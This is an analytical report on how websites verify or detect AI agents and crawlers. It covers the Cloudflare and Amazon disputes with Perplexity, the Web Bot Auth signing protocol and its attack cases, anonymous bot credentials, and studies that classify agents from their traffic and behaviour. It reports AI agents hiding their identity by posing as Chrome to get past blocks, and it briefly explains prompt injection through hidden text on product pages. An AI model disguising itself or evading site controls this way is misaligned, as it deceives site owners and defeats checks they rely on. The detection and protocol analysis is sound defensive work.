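The best-documented dispute over concealment began when Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had banned its two declared crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes the test that followed. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in their robots.txt files and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Its staff then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content.

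According to Cloudflare, Perplexity's client first identified itself by name. After it was blocked, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated the declared traffic at 20–25 million requests a day and the disguised traffic at 3–6 million, spread over tens of thousands of domains. When Cloudflare also blocked the disguised client, Perplexity's answers became less detailed.

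If Cloudflare is right, Perplexity hid its identity only where giving its name meant certain refusal, as one would expect from the first row of the table. In a comparison test, OpenAI's fetcher met the same refusals and stopped trying, both when robots.txt banned it and when the server returned a block page. OpenAI may have had more to lose from being caught hiding, or may have cared less about getting the pages.

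Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised client. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for the 3–6 million requests, which it attributed to Browserbase, the remote-browser service. Perplexity said it used that service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be less than 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower figure.

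Both companies could be partly right. Cloudflare's daily total relies on a fingerprint that it inferred from network traits with machine learning, and unrelated customers of the same browser service might well share those traits. The test domains are stronger evidence, because strangers had no obvious way to learn that they existed, yet Perplexity's answers included their content. A handful of Browserbase requests made for Perplexity would fit both accounts, but those requests would still have been labelled as Chrome after the site had refused requests labelled as Perplexity.

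Fast Company Middle East points out that Perplexity did not deny that its agents bypass robots.txt, and defended this with the familiar argument that they act for a person. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity had a strong case, including its complaint that Cloudflare cannot tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper. That complaint is weaker if the assistant was identifying itself as Chrome, because doing so makes it harder to distinguish from a scraper.

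Cloudflare has since listed Perplexity-User in its public bot directory, along with the address of a key for checking its signatures. The key does not help identify requests that Perplexity leaves unsigned.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit concerns another Perplexity product, the AI assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop inside a user's Amazon account. In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) claimed that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, but then sent Comet in disguised as Google Chrome. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon sued in November.

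In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon argues that agents entering customers' private accounts must identify themselves, as its Conditions of Use require, so that it can protect those customers. It says that criminals can hijack Perplexity's Comet browser to steal data, and that Comet spoils the personalised shopping Amazon has spent decades developing. Perplexity called Amazon's demands bullying. It also said that users' login details stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

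In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from using its agents in Amazon's password-protected systems. An appeals court suspended the order within weeks and heard the case in June. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and the appeals judges had trouble applying it to an AI agent. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Judge Eric Tung said, according to a wire report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

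On 4 August the court lifted the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and read the law as applying to people who do this, not to software tools. On this reading, the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. Circuit Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

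The decision is an important win for Perplexity, but the judges considered who had entered Amazon's computers, and an honest user-agent string would presumably not have changed their conclusion. They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law and its Californian counterpart.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against dangerous agents (MLex, 2026). The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. That could matter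 a lot, because the court assumed in its August ruling that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The lawsuit is still open, and no injunction bars Comet from Amazon's store.

Contract law suits a dispute about disclosure better than hacking law does, because Amazon's conditions require agents to identify themselves. But Amazon's customers accepted those conditions when they opened their accounts, so Amazon still has to show why the maker of a customer's agent should be liable for a breach.

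Amazon has started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta declined. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

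An agent that obeys Amazon's disclosure rule makes itself easier to turn away. Amazon's pop-up message also tells customers that access by Meta's agent, Muse, violates conditions they agreed to, so some of the penalty for hiding may fall on customers rather than on Meta. Goswami (2026) reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, has welcomed Muse. Muse has much less reason to hide there.

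### Is an agent any different from a browser?

In both disputes, Perplexity argues that an agent is its user's tool and owes a website no more disclosure than a browser does. Educated Guesswork makes the fullest case for this view. Its author used to work at Mozilla, which, like the Electronic Frontier Foundation, backed Perplexity in the appeal.

Browser developers have long held that a browser should serve its user even when the site's owner would prefer otherwise. People block ads, enlarge text and translate pages without asking permission. On this view, Comet's assistant is another browser feature, because it clicks the same links and buttons its user would. Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same open-source code as Chrome, also often use Chrome's name, for the same reason earlier browsers called themselves Mozilla. Even Cloudflare now writes, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*,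 that a user agent is "truly a user's agent."

The blog's main concern is that if a shop's terms can require agents to identify themselves, as Amazon argues, a newspaper's terms could require the same of browsers with ad blockers, and the newspaper could sue their developers for not complying. A general duty to disclose might also reveal private facts about users, such as a disability that makes someone rely on an agent to fill in forms.

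Amazon has commercial reasons to object as well. Sellers pay it for prominent placements in search results, and an agent can ignore those placements and rank products by what its user wants. Amazon is also developing its own shopping agents. Its security concerns may still be valid, but these commercial interests are a reason to doubt that honest labelling would satisfy Amazon.

One reply to the tool argument is that an ordinary browser does not contact its developer before each click. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the court opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Amazon's lawyer argued at the hearing that the shopping stops if this connection is cut, so the user cannot be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity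 could ship a smaller model to run on the user's computer, and that Amazon would hardly be happier. That seems right about where the model runs, but control is a harder problem. The blog concedes that a developer can update the assistant remotely or even send it commands that no user asked for, and Amazon can't tell from a request whether it carries out the user's wishes or the developer's.

Agents can also follow instructions hidden in a web page, because a language model receives its user's instructions and the page's text in one stream and doesn't reliably keep them apart. With this attack, called prompt injection, a dishonest seller could hide an instruction in a product photo to make an agent buy the wrong goods or post fake reviews. Educated Guesswork considers prompt injection no worse than a serious security hole in a browser, and shops don't ask browsers to report those. But criminals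 who find such a hole have more profitable uses for it than shopping fraud, whereas a hidden sentence may cost almost nothing to plant. A shop has a fair reason to want to know that a customer is using software with this weakness, although knowing it won't reveal whether anyone has hijacked the agent.

In its statement about Muse, Amazon draws a comparison with food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works for a service that places orders under its own name, but less well for software that logs in as the customer and pays with the customer's card.

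The tool argument seems strongest when an agent reads a page or buys something at the listed price, since the shop gets the same money from the same customer. It is weaker when the other side relies on dealing with a person, as readers of product reviews do. It is also a better excuse for silence than for lying. A personal assistant buying shoes for an employer needn't mention the employer, but shouldn't deny having one if the shopkeeper asks. By that standard, an agent that ticks a box saying "I am not a robot" does something worse than a browser that sends Chrome's name to every site by default.

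### Borrowing a trusted name

A bot that impersonates another bot lets a site see that it is a machine but lies about which one. Many sites that refuse unknown bots admit Google's crawler because they want to appear in search results, and some publishers let it read articles that other visitors have to pay for. A scraper that calls itself Googlebot is trying to get the same access. Kim and colleagues suspected that some of the bots in their university's logs were using other bots' names.

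A scraper might also get in by posing as a browser, but then it has to behave like a person. Opening thousands of pages in an hour looks normal for a search crawler but suspicious for a human. Concealment therefore suits a client that wants only a few pages, while one that wants a whole site is better off impersonating a search crawler.

An unknown bot can gain a lot by impersonating a trusted crawler. If a site admits 20% of unknown bots and 98% of requests under the crawler's name, using that name raises the bot's chance of admission by 78 percentage points. The bot's operator has to weigh this gain against the expected penalty, but part of that penalty falls on the company that runs the real crawler, because an angry site owner may block the crawler or complain publicly about the company.

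A site can safely reward AI agents for declaring themselves only if it has some way to check who is making the declaration. Admitting more declared AI clients, or giving them better pages, makes declaring more attractive to real AI agents and, by the same amount, to impostors. If shops gave ChatGPT's agent better prices, scripts with no AI in them would start to use its name, and the shops would soon have to stop trusting the name.

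## Signed identity: what a cryptographic signature proves

Site owners have traditionally verified a client's claimed name by checking the network address its request comes from. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in 2025, lets the client sign the request instead, so the proof no longer depends on where the client is running.

### Address lists and reverse DNS

A network address is hard to fake, unlike a user-agent string, because a client that gives a false address never receives the page. Many operators publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a site can check whether a visitor claiming to be GPTBot has an address on OpenAI's list.

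Sites can also verify Google's crawler through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into addresses. The site first does a reverse DNS lookup, which takes the visitor's address and returns a name, such as crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com for Google's crawler. Whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, so the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. An impostor fails this second lookup because only Google can decide which addresses belong to names ending in googlebot.com.

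Both checks work well for a company that owns its addresses and uses them only for its crawler. But many agents run on rented cloud machines, where an address that one customer uses on Monday may belong to another on Tuesday. A list of only the operator's current addresses soon goes out of date, while a list of the cloud company's whole range lets every other customer in that range pass the check too. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, adds that little connects such a list to the company renting the machines. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from earlier use.

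Blocking by address can also shut out users who did nothing wrong. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes an AI platform whose users order pizza through agents. If one user attacks a site and the site blocks the platform's addresses, the other users can't order either.

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that became a standard in February 2024. A bot's operator first lists its public key in a file on its own website, by default at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Sites fetch the file over an encrypted connection that confirms the domain, so they know that whoever controls the domain supplied the key.

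The agent's software then signs each request before sending it. A request for a page about a pair of shoes might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /shoes/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
    keyid="hT4v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
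Signature: sig1=:bF3k...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for the page /shoes/42 at shop.example. Web Bot Auth adds the other three headers.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Gives the address where the operator publishes its keys |
| The brackets in `Signature-Input` | List what the signature covers: the method (GET), the shop's domain, the path and the Signature-Agent address |
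| `created` and `expires` | Set the period of validity in seconds since the start of 1970, here one minute from noon UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `keyid` | Identifies the right key in the file by a fingerprint computed from the key itself |
| `tag` | Separates Web Bot Auth signatures from signatures for other purposes |
| `Signature` | Contains the signature |
| `sig1` | Links the three headers, since a request can have more than one signature |

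To make the signature, the agent's software writes out the covered parts of the request and the settings in Signature-Input, one item per line, and signs that text with the private key. The shop's server rebuilds the same text from the request it received. It fetches the key file from agent.example and uses the key that matches the keyid to check the signature. If anyone has changed /shoes/42 to /shoes/43 on the way, the two texts differ and the check fails. The server keeps a copy of the key file so it doesn't need to fetch it for every request.

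Sometimes the shop can't complete the check, for instance because agent.example is offline. Meunier and Major recommend distinguishing this from a failed check, since an outage isn't evidence of dishonesty. They also warn that a stranger chooses which address the shop's server contacts. The server should therefore limit how much it downloads and refuse addresses on the shop's internal network, which an attacker could name.

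*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) notes that most sites leave signature checks to a proxy in front of them, which can fetch each key once for all the sites it serves.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who obtains a signed request can send it again with the same valid signature, which is called a replay. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders, but a misconfigured proxy or a leaked server log could expose them. The signature in the example is of little use to a thief because it works only for one page at one shop, and only for a minute. But the rules also allow an operator to sign just the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent address. That signature works for any page and any action at that shop until it expires, though a dishonest shop still can't use it to impersonate the agent at a different shop.

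Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare advises about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. A site that wants to check can ask the agent to include a nonce, a one-time value, and refuse any request that repeats it. If the site has many servers, they all have to share an up-to-date record of used values, and the draft does not require this.

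By default, the signature also leaves out the body of a request, such as the contents of an order form. To protect the body, an agent has to add a digest, a short code computed from it, and sign that too. The omission matters little for a crawler, which only requests pages, but more for an agent that is buying something.

Operators can change keys without losing their identity, because sites recognise them by the address, not the key. An operator lists the new key next to the old one for a while, then removes the old one. If a thief steals a private key, the only remedy is also to remove the matching public key from the file, since the protocol has no way to notify sites. A site may accept the stolen key until its copy of the file expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. Meunier and Major point out that short signature lifetimes work faster, but these only limit the reuse of existing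 signatures, and a thief with the key can make new ones.

Sites also have to look up stored keys by both address and keyid. Suppose a scraper's operator publishes a key at scraper.example and sends a signed request to a shop, which fetches the key and stores it. The scraper then signs a second request with the same key but gives OpenAI's address in the Signature-Agent header. If the shop searches its stored keys by keyid alone, it finds the scraper's key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect or stop this because the shop never fetches OpenAI's key file. If the shop searches under OpenAI's address instead, it won't find the scraper's key.

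According to the minutes of an IETF (2025) meeting in Montreal, the engineer Jonathan Hoyland raised the related problem that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address. A copied public key doesn't let the copier sign anything, but it could confuse a site about whose key it is. The current draft therefore recommends that operators sign the key file with each key it lists, which a copier can't do.

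### What a valid signature shows

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request.

Anyone can register a domain cheaply and publish a key there. If a site blocks a scraper under one domain, its operator can return under another with an equally valid signature, and the draft includes nothing to prevent this. A valid signature from a domain with no history is therefore no reason to trust the client. The draft is meant to let honest clients build a reputation, by letting a site recognize that today's visitor is the same party as last month's.

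The signature also doesn't show that the signer is an AI. Any program can sign its requests. Lee mentions that Cloudflare's URL Scanner does, although scanning web addresses is a job for ordinary software. When a shop receives a signed request from ChatGPT's agent, the signature gives it the signer's address. To conclude that an AI is visiting, the shop also needs OpenAI's description of its product or a directory that someone else maintains. If OpenAI let human testers send requests with the same key, the shop couldn't tell.

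Meunier and Major write that a site that receives an unsigned request has "learned nothing about the sender". The visitor could be a person, a script, an agent hiding what it is, or an agent whose operator hasn't started signing requests yet.

When an agent uses a rented remote browser, the draft allows both the agent and the browser company to sign. In its example, Alice's agent signs the request first, and the remote browser then adds a second signature that covers the first. A shop can then tell apart two customers of the same browser company. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

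### The four cases again

A signature works well for the blogger visited by a training crawler. If the crawler signs its requests, the blogger can block or admit its address without keeping a list of networks. The blogger still can't tell what the company will do with the posts. The company also doesn't learn whether a person wrote them, because Web Bot Auth covers only requests for pages, not the pages themselves.

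Signing is much harder for the shopping agent in its user's own browser. If the developer put the same private key in every copy of the software, anyone could extract it and sign as the agent. If every copy had its own key, the key would identify the user, which Meunier and Major advise against because sites could use it for tracking. The developer could instead sign on its own servers, but the browser would then have to contact those servers before each request, and this would strengthen the argument from Amazon's lawsuit about who is really accessing the store.

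A scraper that uses a well-known crawler's name can't produce a valid signature for that crawler's address, but it can leave its requests unsigned. A missing signature exposes the scraper only if the site knows that the real crawler signs every request. Signing only some requests therefore lets a site confirm some genuine visits but hardly helps it recognise an impostor. If a company signs 5% of its crawler's requests, for example, a site that refused all unsigned requests under the crawler's name would turn away 95% of the real ones, so it has to fall back on the old address checks.

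Web Bot Auth can't be used in the phone call between the booking agent and the restaurant's AI receptionist, because it works only in web requests and neither side sends one to the other.

### Who signs, and how much

Meunier (2025) presented the first drafts of the protocol to the IETF's web protocol group on 15 May 2025. Cloudflare began to accept signatures in its verified bots programme on 1 July, before the IETF chartered an official working group that October. The working group adopted the protocol as its own draft on 1 September 2026, when companies had already been using it for more than a year. The draft is now an official work in progress, and engineers can still change it.

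The large AI companies have started to sign, but most do so only partially. The table combines Rijo's account with his later report on Meta.

| Company | What it signs | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for users | Outgoing requests in general |
| Google | Requests under the address agent.bot.goog | A subset, described as experimental in May 2026 |
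| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running customers' agents | One key for the whole service, with separate keys for customers planned |
| Meta | Requests from Muse and from Meta-WebIndexer, a search crawler | A small number as of 30 October 2026 |

The OpenAI entry doesn't cover GPTBot or ChatGPT-User, which are separate clients. Amazon uses a single key, so a shop can recognise the service but can't tell which customer's agent is visiting. A rented browser's signature has the same weakness.

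Meta's signatures are the newest. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed them in his company's traffic data. They began around 12 October 2026, and Meta's public documentation still didn't mention them at the end of the month. The change is notable because Amazon had complained that Muse didn't identify itself. Segura didn't say how many of Muse's requests were signed, or what share. He concluded that sites still need to recognise Meta's agents by other traits. DataDome sells that kind of detection, but his conclusion seems right if most of Muse's requests carry no signature.

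Google advises sites to keep IP address and reverse DNS checks as the default and to use signatures as a supplement. This is sensible for verifying Google's own requests, because Google owns its addresses and signs only some requests. The advice is less useful to small operators on rented machines, for whom address and reverse DNS checks never worked well.

Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* says that Visa and Mastercard have also built shopping schemes on Web Bot Auth to help shops recognise agents registered with a payment network.

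### Who decides which signatures count

A site could check signatures itself and keep its own list of trusted addresses. Few small sites will do so, and for many of them a company like Cloudflare will effectively decide which agents to trust. Cloudflare keeps a public directory with two main groups. Verified bots mostly work for a single company that is open about what they do. Signed agents take instructions from end users, and the platform they run on signs their requests. The first signed agents, in August 2025, were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The same software can be used in both groups. Cloudflare's remote browser is a signed agent, but Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which uses that browser, is a verified bot with its own signature.

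Operators have to apply, and Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) announced a page where they can track an application and state how their bots use content. That statement is a declared signal, even when the bot has a signature. Cloudflare can check parts of it against the bot's behavior. Since October, it has been checking whether verified bots follow robots.txt and respect HTTP 429, the response that tells a client it is sending too many requests.

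The website Agent Community objects that this programme is centralised, because operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots whose traffic goes quiet. It accepts that these rules are useful quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers, but considers them gatekeeping for everybody else.

The volume threshold seems to be the strongest part of the objection. A new agent can sign every request correctly and still count as an unknown bot at the sites where it needs to build up enough traffic to qualify. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in who gets recognised, because a site can only charge a crawler it can identify. It opened a test of its system for charging crawlers on the same day it started to accept signatures.

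Defenders of Web Bot Auth can answer that none of this is part of the protocol. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, required the design to work without a prior relationship between an agent and a site. Any site can fetch any operator's key without asking Cloudflare, and an operator needs only a domain, not a block of IP addresses or a contract. Cloudflare has also proposed a format that other organisations could use for their own lists of signing agents.

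This is a good answer to the charge that the protocol requires a gatekeeper, but it doesn't show that the web will do without one. The draft deliberately leaves open how a signer earns trust, so someone has to judge signers for site owners who don't want to study thousands of unfamiliar addresses. With email, anyone can run a mail server and sign its messages, but a few large providers largely decide whether those messages reach an inbox. Several competing directories would reduce Cloudflare's power over agents, but an agent's operator would then have to satisfy every directory.

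### Authorisation without a name

At the Montreal meeting, Eric Rescorla was one of three engineers who pushed back on the drafts and asked the group to define the problem first. He and Barnes have since proposed an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026). They worry that sites can easily discriminate against particular bots if every bot has to identify itself. Many sites mainly want to know that a bot meets some standard and won't overload them, which a bot can prove without giving its name.

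Suppose a start-up wants its bot to compare prices at 500 shops. It first registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets bot operators, for example by checking that they are registered companies. The anchor gives the start-up an endorsement, a digitally signed certificate. When the bot first visits a shop, it sends a zero-knowledge proof instead of the certificate itself. This is data that proves the bot has a valid certificate from that anchor without revealing which certificate it is, so the shop learns only that the bot belongs to one of the anchor's customers.

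The proof described so far would let the bot apply repeatedly, each time as a different customer. To prevent this, the proof includes a number called a nullifier, which depends on the certificate, the shop's domain name and the current period, such as a week. The same certificate produces the same number at the same shop during that period, so the shop can refuse a second application. The number is different at another shop, and the two shops can't use it to tell that they have the same visitor.

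The shop, or a company acting for it, then issues a credential for a limited number of requests. Rescorla and Barnes use Anonymous Credit Tokens, which Cloudflare's 2025 article explains in simplified form. The credential contains a counter, which might start at 1,000. With each request, the bot proves that its counter is above zero, and the server returns a new credential with the counter reduced by one. The full method hides the counter's value from the server, because a server that could see it might give one client an unusual number and recognise that client on its next visit.

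The bot could send a new zero-knowledge proof with every request instead of using the credential. But a proof takes far more computation and data than the credential, so in this design the bot sends one proof per shop in each period and uses the credential afterwards.

This scheme is enough for a site that is mainly worried about load. But it can't support lists of particular bots, so a publisher can't use it to admit Google's crawler and refuse ByteDance's. It also can't match a bot to its name in robots.txt or let a site review one bot's record over time. Rescorla and Barnes chose these limits deliberately. If Liu and colleagues' test sites had admitted crawlers this way, they could have detected that some crawler ignored robots.txt, but the credential wouldn't have identified it as Bytespider. For that, they would have needed its user-agent string or network address, which the scheme doesn't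 hide.

An anchor could also certify that its customers are AI agents. A site would then have a signed statement that its visitor is an AI, without learning whose it is. Web Bot Auth can't provide this. The statement would be only as reliable as the anchor's checks, and an AI that wanted to pass as human could still avoid registering. If an anchor issued certificates to both people and bots, the certificate would not show which one a visitor was.

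The proposal is less convincing as a cure for gatekeeping, because it shifts some power from individual sites to the anchors. Bots would need anchors that most sites accept, and Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that this is easiest with only a few anchors. They suggest that a large network that hosts many sites could act as its own anchor. Such a network couldn't use a bot's credentials to track it from site to site, but it could refuse to register the bot.

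It is also at an early stage. Rescorla and Barnes say that their draft has not had significant security analysis and that the nullifier in the system they build on may not yet include the shop's identity. If it doesn't, a bot might be unable to use one certificate at several shops. If registration is cheap, an operator can multiply its limit by collecting many certificates.

### The user behind the agent

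Rescorla and Barnes want to hide the bot's operator. Cloudflare has raised a separate concern about the privacy of the person an agent works for. In October 2025 it wrote that extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to their individual users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk". It recommended anonymous credentials, which would let a site limit one abusive user without identifying anyone.

A later Cloudflare product comes closer to identifying individuals. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Cloudflare now offers users a permanent web address as an identity they can assign to their agents, so that a shop's software can recognize whom it is dealing with. Users opt in and can remain pseudonymous. But if an agent shows the same address at every shop, the shops can combine their purchase records without learning who the customer is.

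In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) described how a website may bear the loss when the person behind a remotely hosted agent abuses an account or disputes a purchase. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes the controls that came with the paper, which let Cloudflare's customers see which personal agents visit their sites, block some of them only on pages with advertising, and act against a single account behind a shared agent.

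The last of these uses a hashed user ID. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, Cloudflare converts the login details a user enters at a site into an opaque code that is unique to that site. If one of a thousand people who use the same agent tests stolen passwords, the site can block that person's code without blocking the other 999. Two sites can't match their users by comparing codes. A site has to switch the feature on.

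This is a practical solution to the pizza problem, and it reveals little to a site that already knows its account holders. Users have to trust Cloudflare, which processes the login details to make the code. The code also exists only where people log in, so a newspaper can't use it for an agent that reads free articles. And since the code comes from the account and not the software, it should be the same whether a person logs in directly or an agent logs in for them. The site can use it to identify the customer, but not to determine whether the customer or an AI is using the account.

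Cloudflare wants open standards that would let an agent prove who runs it and whom it works for. It has announced a coalition to take this work to the IETF but hasn't named the members. The paper focuses on agents that run on remote machines and only briefly covers those on a user's own computer.

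## Recognising an AI that does not declare itself

When a client sends an ordinary browser's name and doesn't sign its requests, a site can still get some evidence about it from its network address, its browser's traits, and the way it clicks and types. A chat offers no clicks to observe, but the other party can study the wording and timing of the messages.

### What traffic gives away

A request from a data centre usually comes from software, since few people run a browser there. There are many exceptions, because companies and privacy services relay their users' traffic through data-centre addresses. The encryption methods that a client lists when it sets up a secure connection provide more evidence. Each browser has a typical list, so a script that claims to be Chrome may send a list that doesn't match Chrome's. Once the page loads, the site's own script can read traits such as screen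 size, fonts and time zone, and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, measured how much each kind of evidence helps to identify a visitor. They built a seven-page test site and recorded 30 visits from each of six AI agents and three conventional crawlers, plus visits from 30 people. They then tested how well a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, could identify the visitor from one kind of evidence at a time.

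| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |

The behaviour score excludes the crawlers because they never ran the script that recorded behaviour. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed in how they used the pointer and keyboard, but their connections and headers were almost identical, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from either.

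Request timing worked well only when measured over a whole visit. The researchers also report F1 scores, which reach 1 when a classifier finds every member of a class and includes nothing else. Timing alone scored about 0.3 after the first few requests, while all the evidence combined passed 0.6 after three requests. A site that has to admit or refuse a visitor at the first request therefore has much less evidence to use than the table suggests.

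### An agent in its user's own browser

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven AI agents, five of which run on the user's own computer. The agents each booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site, 1,000 times in all, and 56 students did the same tasks. A classifier for telling the seven agents and the humans apart scored an F1 of 0.82 using browser traits and 0.999 using behaviour. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the next target, and several agents filled in a text field in one step. The students typed far more slowly and unevenly.

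Browser traits did worse because a local agent inherits them from its computer. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use all looked the same. Even 0.82 probably overstates how well browser traits work. The students used their own machines, and none happened to share an agent's traits. A shopper who hands the browser over to an agent shares all of them, along with the home network address and the login. Only behaviour then distinguishes the two, and an agent that mostly reads produces little of it. Neither study tested visits in which a person and an agent took turns.

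Behaviour also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The classifier may sometimes have mistaken one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to a site that only needs to separate agents from people. Adding browser traits brought the score back above 0.93, but the training and test data came from the same computers, so the classifier may partly have recognised the researchers' machines.

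Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, which suggests that they relied on Manus declaring itself. The other six agents finished their tasks, although in two cases Cloudflare blocked requests from the AI company's servers while the agent continued in the local browser. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

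Many detectors can classify a session only as human or bot, which is part of why AI agents are hard to recognise. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such classifiers and tested them on sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth classified none that way. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the retrained classifiers recognised every agent. That perfect score may overstate their accuracy, because the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), while Claude did ten other tasks, and the conventional bots were simulated.

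Choudhary and colleagues traced the signal to the software that passes Claude's clicks to the browser, not to how a language model reasons. This kind of detector finds automation, so an ordinary script using the same software might look much like an AI. An update to that software could also remove the signal, which is why Wang and colleagues expect an arms race.

Such detectors are most likely to mistake people for AI agents if they browse differently from the 56 students. Like an agent, a password manager fills in a field in one step, and someone who navigates by keyboard hardly moves the pointer. Mauro Migliardi of Padua University says in Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* that people who clear their browsing data to protect their privacy also "look like a machine".

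### Telling a human from an AI in conversation

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put 786 people into online groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. The groups ranked survival items, debated a self-driving car's moral dilemma or invented a film plot. In many groups one or two members were AIs with ordinary first names, and nobody had told the participants that this was possible. Afterwards the participants judged whether each teammate was human.

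Across 1,572 judgments, the judges did no better than chance at telling AIs from humans. They labelled 32% of the AIs and 28% of the humans as AI. They often mentioned quick or scripted replies in their explanations, although across all the groups the AIs took longer to reply than the humans.

The transcripts contained plenty of evidence that the participants didn't use. The AIs used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words such as "the" and "of" than the humans. A classifier trained on such features reached an AUC of 0.983, meaning it gave a randomly chosen AI a higher score than a randomly chosen human 98.3% of the time. In groups with two humans and one AI, it picked out the AI in 95.3% of cases, against 33.3% for guessing. It did just as well without any information about timing.

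The comparison is rather unfair to the humans. The classifier had learned from labelled conversations with the same AIs, it saw each discussion after it had ended, and in the 95.3% test it only had to choose one suspect out of three. The participants had no examples and no reason to be suspicious. An agent that meets a stranger in a negotiation is closer to the participants' position than to the classifier's. Yan and colleagues therefore show that the evidence exists, but not that an unprepared machine would find it.

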